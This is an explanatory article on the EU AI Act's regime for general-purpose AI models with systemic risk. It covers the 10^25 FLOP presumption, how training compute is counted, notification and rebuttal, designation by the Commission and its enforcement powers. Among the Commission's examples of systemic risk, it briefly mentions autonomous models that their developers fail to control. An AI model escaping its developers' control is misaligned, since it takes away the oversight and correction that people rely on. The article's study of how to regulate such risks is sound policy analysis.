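# The EU AI Act's power to designate general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

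## What the Act means by a model with systemic risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products and services. Its fifth chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies build into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Companies that offer such a model in the EU must generally document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Much heavier duties apply to a smaller class called "general-purpose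 AI models with systemic risk".

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether for money or free of charge and wherever the provider is based. How general a model must be is partly a matter of judgement. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps that computers perform) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions, such as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, which meets both criteria but is not general-purpose.

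National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. It acts through its AI Office, which Article 3 defines as a function of the Commission, so the Act's references to the office are legally references to the Commission. In practice, the office does work such as collecting information from providers and holding technical talks with them, and the Commission takes the formal decisions, including designation, the decision that a particular model belongs to the systemic-risk class. A scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects, advises the office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model.

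### A late addition to a law about uses

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its uses, and the Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Mondaq's *EU AI Regulation* describes how a model that can serve many purposes did not fit the original scheme. During 2023 the Parliament pressed for strict rules on what negotiators then called foundation models. On 10 November Germany, France and Italy came out strongly against this, and the Council preferred self-regulation through codes of conduct, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*. The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept separate tiers of duties but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

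The last round of talks opened on the afternoon of 6 December 2023, and Agence Europe reported that negotiators reached agreement on general-purpose models within the first 22 hours. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) described the terms, based on a document seen by the news site Euractiv. Models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train would automatically count as "systemic", and a new annex would set out criteria for adding others. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces parts of the deal to the Parliament's and the Council's positions, and others to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's laws on large online platforms.

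The Act uses training compute because it was one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities when the Act entered into force, according to Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. The recital does not explain how the figure of 10^25 was derived. It provides only for an "initial" threshold, which the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. Before the rules applied, the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimated that training a model with that much compute cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were doing so. The day after the political agreement on the Act, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) objected that the threshold was too high, arguing that even models at 10^24 FLOP carry safety and cybersecurity risks too serious for self-regulation.

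### Two definitions

Under Article 3(64), a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models of that kind. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, and the European Commission expressly declines in its guidelines to tie it to a fixed level.

Systemic risk, in Article 3(65), has three parts:

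1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. It has "a significant impact on the Union market", due either to the models' reach or to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The effects in question are those on fundamental rights, public security, safety, public health and society as a whole.
3. It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning that it can pass from the model into the many products that other companies build on it.

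The European Commission's examples include models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and autonomous models that their developers fail to control.

General-purpose models with systemic risk are a separate category from "high-risk AI systems", which the Act covers in a different chapter. An AI system is high-risk because of its use, for instance as a safety component in a regulated product or for remote biometric identification. The rules on general-purpose models apply to the model itself, however it is used. A company that builds its own general-purpose model into a high-risk system has to satisfy both sets of rules.

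### Two routes into the class

Under Article 51(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides have "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to what point (a) describes. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, based on criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of users.

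Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls Article 51(1)(a) the "compute threshold condition". This label is a little misleading, because the legal condition is capability and training compute is only evidence of it.

Point (b) can cover models less capable than the most advanced ones. Such a model might still have an equivalent impact because very many people use it, or because of what the European Commission calls scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

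### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

On the plainer reading of Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities counts as a model with systemic risk for that reason alone. The article requires only that a model meet "any" of its conditions, and point (a) does not mention market impact or spread along the value chain. Recital 111 supports this reading, providing that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". The European Commission applies the Act this way, treating a model as one with systemic risk from the moment it meets either condition.

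Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, disagree. They accept that the wording points that way "at first glance", but argue from the Act's purpose and structure that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also present systemic risk in the full sense of Article 3(65). Otherwise, they write, every frontier model would count as systemically risky, even one that could not cause harm of that kind because, for example, it had near-perfect guardrails.

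Their best support is Article 52(2), in the European Commission's consolidated text. It allows the provider of a model that meets point (a) to argue that "exceptionally" the model "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks" and so should not be classified as a model with systemic risk. If high-impact capabilities were enough to establish systemic risk, a provider that conceded its model had them could never win this argument. The legislators evidently accepted that a model can have these capabilities without posing systemic risk, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that there may be such cases.

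The same provision, however, puts the burden of proof on the provider. Under Article 52(3), if the provider's arguments fall short, the model counts as one with systemic risk, and the European Commission does not have to establish each part of Article 3(65) first. On the Commission's interpretation, the duties apply while it considers the arguments, and a provider that succeeds is free of them only once it learns of the decision. That makes sense only if the model was in the class from the start. The text fits neither reading perfectly, but it is closer to the first, under which high-impact capabilities are enough to bring a model into the class and the absence of systemic risk is a defence the provider has to prove.

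The defence may be of little use. Hacker and colleagues give guardrails as their example, but the Commission's guidelines rule out mitigations, existing or planned, as a ground for exclusion, because the underlying risk remains and the provider must keep assessing and mitigating it. This is sensible, since a provider whose safeguards took its model out of the class would no longer be legally required to keep them working. Still, one could argue that a refusal to help with weapons, once trained into a model, is one of the model's "specific characteristics". The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

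Point (b) is also hard to reconcile with the stricter reading, under which the Commission would have to show a risk in the sense of Article 3(65) for every model in the class. That risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which a model designated purely for its impact may not have. The words "or an impact" would then have almost no effect. In its questions and answers, the European Commission avoids this problem by describing systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", which is considerably broader than the definition it cites.

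### What "specific" leaves out

Hacker and colleagues are on firmer ground when they criticise the definition itself. The word "specific" allows three readings, they point out, and much depends on the choice:

- If it refers to a category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, very little qualifies, because older models present the same categories.
- If it refers to a level of risk, a risk qualifies when it is markedly more probable or more severe in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would count if frontier models gave attackers far more of it than older models do.
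- If it is enough that the most advanced models have the capability in question, even though lesser models share it, then false statements and large-scale discrimination could count as well.

They would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second prevails. The second reading matches the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the Commission's guidelines.

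The second reading has the odd result that a risk can be high in absolute terms and still not be systemic, if old and new models present it equally. One of their examples is "nudification", the production of fake nude images of real people, which image models well behind the frontier can do. The EU has since dealt with that harm through the Act's rules on uses, which since 2 December 2026 have banned AI systems that make such images without consent.

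The requirement of an impact on the "Union market" raises a similar difficulty. If "market" means commerce, large-scale discrimination might fall outside the definition for lack of a measurable economic effect. Hacker and colleagues argue for a broader sense, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market. The wording partly supports this reading, since it lists negative effects on fundamental rights among the possible causes of a market impact.

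Critics also complain that as better models appear, older frontier models drop out of the class although their risks have not changed. This looks overstated for models above 10^25 FLOP, because the presumption rests on a fixed number until the Commission amends it, and the Commission compares a model with its rivals as they stand at the time of notification. The critics' proposed remedy would address the complaint in any case, by defining systemic risk broadly and then stating separately, and openly as a policy choice, which models carry the extra duties, whether by compute, benchmark scores or company size.

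The legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not adopt the idea. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", does not amend Articles 51 to 55, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment marks in Articles 51 or 52. The definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk are also unchanged.

### The extra duties and their dates

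Article 55 gives providers of models in the class four duties on top of the general ones, which the European Commission summarises in its FAQ:

- **Evaluation.** They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of it.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** They must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development.
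- **Incident reporting.** They must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay.
- **Cybersecurity.** They must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure on which it runs.

These instructions are broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. Companies that release models under free and open-source licences can normally skip part of the documentation, but not for a model with systemic risk.

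The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the European Commission could not enforce them, and the AI Office relied on what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

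## The 10^25 FLOP presumption, notification and rebuttal

Whether a provider owes the extra duties depends first on its own count of the compute used to train its model. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the Act does not explain how to calculate that total. Recital 111 gives pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as examples of what to include, and the European Commission set out the details in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines.

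### What goes into the count

Providers should generally count all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes every computation that directly updates the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), so post-training counts as well as pre-training. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts, including after release, as work on the same model. A provider therefore cannot restart the count by renaming an updated version.

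If a provider trains a model on synthetic data (data generated by a model) that is not publicly accessible, it counts the compute used to generate that data, including any samples it discarded. In the European Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. A provider that merges existing models into a new one also counts the compute used to train them.

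Several items stay outside the count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming, which only diagnose the model
- research that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during post-training

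The exclusion for distillation is large. A company could train a parent model with 10^26 FLOP and use its outputs to train a much smaller model. The smaller model's total would include the compute used to generate those outputs, if they were not public, but not the compute used to train the parent. The smaller model could therefore have much of the parent's ability and still stay below the threshold.

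*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft guidelines, asked the Commission to drop the rule on synthetic data, arguing that usually only part of a synthetic dataset ends up in the training mix and that companies cannot isolate the compute used to generate that part. The Commission kept the rule. Because the rule also counts discarded samples, a provider does not need to trace which samples it used, but it still has to separate the discarded samples from failed experiments.

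### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers may use any method as long as they document their assumptions, and the European Commission describes two. The hardware-based approach multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak they reach. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and 50% utilisation. On those figures, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

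The architecture-based approach starts from the size of the model. It has a simple approximation for large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate how to correct the parameters.

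Two models from 2024 show how the arithmetic works. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, gives the same figure.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is not dense. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The Commission states the formula for dense models and total parameters, so applying it here means adapting it. The active parameters give the better estimate, because they determine how many operations the training took:

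6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the threshold. Both figures cover only pre-training, so the full totals are somewhat higher. To reach 10^25, DeepSeek would have had to use about twice as much compute on everything else as it did on pre-training.

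The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider could properly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was 1.04 × 10^25. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so using less precise arithmetic does not reduce the total.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended requiring providers to use both methods, because a large gap between the results can expose a false or careless report. The Commission lets providers choose one.

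### Modifying another company's model

A company that adapts a model trained by someone else can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original model is in the systemic-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 when it is not. For a model of Llama's size, the test would be almost four times stricter if the company did not know the original compute and could not estimate it.

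A company that exceeds the one-third threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for the modified model. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how so large a change would affect the risks. It concedes that few modifications are currently that large.

The final rule also addresses a complaint in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. Under the draft, the compute used for the original model and for the modification could be added together, so a small firm might have moved a model just below 10^25 FLOP into the systemic-risk class by making a trivial change. Now a firm that makes a trivial change is normally not subject to the rules for providers.

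However, compute is a weak guide to the underlying question of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For example, removing a model's safeguards can change the risk with very little compute.

### Notifying the Commission

Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. For now, a provider has this duty only if its model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or if it modifies a model already in the systemic-risk class using more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP matched the most capable models, it would belong in the class under the wording of Article 51, but its provider would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission would have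 to find the model itself and designate it.

Providers usually have to notify the European Commission early. Companies allocate compute before they train, according to Recital 112, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its use of compute for as long as the model exists, because later training can still push the total over the threshold.

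Erben and colleagues examined when a provider can be said to know that its model will cross the threshold. Three to twelve months before training, a company has an approximate size in mind but little certainty. Between a few days and two weeks before training, it has fixed the configuration and committed the chips, and they consider this the most practical time to require notice. Waiting until training ends would give an exact figure, but typically two to six months later, after the company has spent the money. Because nobody can test the model before training, they also recommend a fuller report after training and another once the model is final.

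The first notice can be short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider estimated it. Providers that were training or planning such a model for later release on 2 August 2025 had two weeks from that date to notify.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider that wants to contest the classification has to do so in the same notice. Article 52(2) allows it to attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its training compute, for instance because an inefficient training run produced a mediocre model. The provider can also concede that the model has these capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk for some reason other than its safeguards.

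The provider bears a heavy burden of proof. The European Commission asks for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. It expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one whose model used 10^26.

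The timing makes rebuttal harder. Notice is normally due around the start of training, so a provider has to argue about the abilities of a model that does not yet exist, and its best evidence is a forecast from smaller training runs. The Commission compares the model with those that exist at notification, so a provider's expectation that rivals will overtake it before release does not help its case.

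If the Commission intends to reject a provider's arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision, hears the provider's reply and gives it access to the file. A rejection under Article 52(3) confirms that the model has been classified as having systemic risk since it met the condition. Because the duties apply in the meantime and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, a provider that plans to release its model soon has to prepare for full compliance even if it contests the classification.

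After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or if the provider's information turns out to be incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later.

Article 52(5) lets providers of models that the Commission has designated request reassessment after six months. It does not extend this right to providers whose models were classified as having systemic risk through the presumption, however far those models fall behind the frontier.

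There is no public record of a provider attempting a rebuttal. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which looks back on the first year, mentions information from providers and technical dialogues with them, but no contested classification. A provider may still have attempted one, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments it receives or its decisions on them.

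### Is 10^25 still the right number?

One argument for a compute threshold is that a company can calculate compute from its training plan, before there is a model to benchmark. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders such as cloud companies could check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that compute costs money, so the threshold falls on companies with large resources. Industry largely accepts the use of compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* favors capability tests in the long run and proposes them as an optional alternative, but calls compute the most appropriate quantitative proxy for now.

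The threshold also assumes that training compute tracks capability, and the case for that is weaker. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute, and Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Some models also improve their answers by computing for longer when they respond, which adds nothing to the training total. Epoch AI's list of models at or above the threshold includes Inflection-2, a 2023 model trained with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but not DeepSeek-V3. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises such one-dimensional thresholds as a departure from the Act's original, technologically neutral design.

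Much of the disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold is about its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of ability should fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to cover only the few models at the frontier should rise with the size of the largest training runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024.

Supporters of a higher threshold point to how many models now qualify. Epoch AI's latest detailed count, which runs to about mid-2025, lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Many of the compute estimates are rough because developers often disclose too little, so Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 qualifying models by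 the end of 2028.

The Commission has to deal with far fewer companies than models, though each new model still needs its own risk assessment. The chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have models in the class. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, some of which may not offer them in the EU.

Those who want a higher threshold usually ask for 10^26 FLOP. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asked for this figure before the duties began in August 2025, arguing that the existing threshold covered models less capable than those the legislators had intended to cover. Erben and colleagues recommended the same figure so that the regulator could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating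 ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision.

In mid-2025, raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would have removed nearly every model from the class. Epoch AI gives a compute figure for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and only two exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, by a more speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both listed models from the French company Mistral would have dropped out. The effect might not have lasted, however. If training runs kept growing at their earlier pace, they would become ten times larger in about a year and a half, which is why Erben and colleagues also propose reviewing the threshold twice a year.

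There is a good safety argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Because training becomes more efficient, a new model trained with that much compute is likely to be more capable than a 2023 model trained with the same amount. If the older model deserved scrutiny, the newer one deserves at least as much, unless society has become better at withstanding the harm it could do. Keeping the threshold also means the Commission hears about such models before release. If the threshold were higher, the Commission would have to find and designate them individually.

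Article 52(2) lets providers rebut the presumption only in exceptional cases, and the Commission sets a demanding standard. Rebuttal is therefore a poor way to release dozens of ordinary models from the class, although defenders of the current threshold can point out that it is open to providers of harmless models. The Act's wording supports a higher threshold, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Whether a higher threshold would also be safe depends on how readily the Commission would designate models below it.

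### The power to change it

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts itself, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, and the Commission accepts that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary", though in practice it judges what is necessary. It could also add thresholds alongside the present one.

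In January 2025, France asked for the threshold to be updated by that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025, and a review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April 2026 it had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 keeps the 10^25 figure, and there is no sign that the Commission has since adopted a delegated act to change it.

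## Designation by the Commission and the powers behind it

The compute presumption works only if providers count their training compute honestly and report the result. It also misses models that matter for other reasons. Article 52 gives the Commission a separate designation power to deal with each problem.

Under Article 52(1), the European Commission may designate a model with systemic risk that it learns about without being notified. Recital 113 mentions two ways this can happen. Either the provider failed to notify the Commission, or nobody had known that the model met the requirements. A clear example would be a company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and did not notify the Commission. The model would already have counted as one with systemic risk, so the decision would mainly record this, and the company would also risk a fine for not notifying.

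Article 52(4) covers models that are not yet classified as having systemic risk but that the Commission considers equivalent to the most advanced ones. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission's decision places such a model in the class, so the extra duties begin only when the Commission makes that decision.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

For a designation under Article 52(4), the Commission has to take seven things into account:

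1. the number of parameters
2. the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
3. the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use
4. the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each kind
5. benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use
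6. whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market
7. the number of registered end-users

Reach is the only one of the annex's seven criteria with a numerical threshold. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. This presumption is much weaker than the compute presumption, because it settles only that criterion and does not classify the model as having systemic risk.

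The annex does not specify how to weigh the criteria or how many a model must meet. Recital 111 calls only for an "overall assessment", which leaves the European Commission broad discretion. The Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can also amend the annex by delegated act.

### Alerts from the panel

The European Commission has recruited 60 experts for the scientific panel, who took up their posts in June 2026. Article 90 lets them send the AI Office a qualified alert if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51. An alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact point at the provider. Under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least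 a simple majority of the panel's members must support it, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled.

Article 52(4) links designation to alerts about a concrete risk but not to alerts that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, even though Recital 113 describes the whole alert system as a way to find unclassified models. This should matter little in practice, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative whatever kind of alert it receives.

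### Reassessment

A provider whose model has been designated under Article 52(4) can ask the Commission to reconsider once six months have passed since the decision. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then, such as better rival models or a sharp fall in the number of users. The Commission must take the request into account, but it does not have to reassess the model. If it does and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

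This reassessment procedure is therefore of little use to a provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start. That provider would have to ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. The procedure also does not cover designations under Article 52(1). The Commission could arguably use either power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP that matches the best models, and its choice would decide whether the provider could later ask for reassessment.

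### A protein model as a test case

ESM3 is EvolutionaryScale's family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for medicine, but it might also help someone develop a biological weapon. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3.

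They judge that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps between forming an intention to attack and releasing a biological agent. The ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, and other researchers doubt that tools of this kind add much to the real-world risk. On the legal side, they point out that Annex XIII expressly mentions biological sequences and that ESM3 is at the frontier of protein design. Its training compute, about 10^24 FLOP, is a tenth of the threshold, but Article 51(1)(b) does not require any particular amount.

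ESM3 could arguably be designated on the criteria alone. It scores poorly on size and compute, and Qureshi and colleagues give no user numbers, so a designation would have to rest on the kind of data it handles and its performance. That might be enough, since the annex sets no minimum.

The Commission can designate only a general-purpose model, and ESM3 may not be one. Qureshi and colleagues find some support for treating it as general-purpose in Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, should count as general. But ESM3 neither takes in nor produces human language, so it fails the Commission's rule of thumb, and the guidelines give a model trained to simulate physical systems as an example of one that is not general-purpose. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII does not show that ESM3 qualifies, because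 a broadly capable language model can handle such sequences too.

There is also a problem with the compute figure. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and give 771 billion training tokens. The usual approximation gives far less:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The same calculation gives about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, so the published figure is probably for that version. The paper is mainly about the small version, which is the one anybody can download. If the estimate is roughly right, the small version also falls well short of the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models.

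Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They want the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate the model and then revise its guidelines. The Commission could do this because its guidelines are not binding, but the provider would have a good argument against the designation in court. Amending the Act so that the Commission could designate specialised models directly would be slower but legally much safer.

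### No designation yet

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission designating a model under either power, or of the panel issuing a qualified alert. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's other work at its 23 November meeting and does not mention an alert. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts, so an unpublished one could exist.

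The Commission does not seem to have published its list of models with systemic risk. Article 52(6) requires it to publish the list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline. Until the list is published, a company that builds on someone else's model has no official way to check whether the provider must meet the extra obligations for models with systemic risk.

### What the Commission can demand

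Some of the information needed to find an undeclared model may come from outside the provider. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the EU's cybersecurity agency has had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September and is testing both.

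Under Article 91, the European Commission can require a provider to hand over its compliance documents and any other information needed to judge whether it is following the Act. The Commission can also request information that the scientific panel needs for its work. These requests can go to the provider of any general-purpose model, including one below the compute threshold.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It may do this either to judge compliance when the provider's information is not enough, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the class. This wording fits poorly when the Commission only suspects that a model belongs in the class. If the panel issues an alert, however, Article 90(2) lets the Commission use any of these powers to assess the matter.

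For such tests, the European Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out the details. Access can extend to the model's weights (its learned parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the testers were doing. This is sensible, since a provider that could watch the tests could prepare for the next round.

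Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" first, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Oddly, the Commission's power to order a provider to comply with its obligations mentions only the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, not the extra ones in Article 55. The Commission can make a provider reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can still restrict the model where "necessary and appropriate", or fine the provider.

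Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To do so, it must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, failed to answer a request or answered it misleadingly, refused access to a model, or ignored a corrective measure. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. It also describes a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 applies the same ceiling to all four violations.

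Fining a provider takes time because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In emergencies, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage and a first examination points to an infringement, it can keep a model off the market.

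### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described two strands, one on safety and security and the other mostly on copyright and transparency.

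Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic received requests. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, names both as recipients, along with Google, but cites no document, so it does not settle the question. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, writes that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, named no companies when she announced the requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

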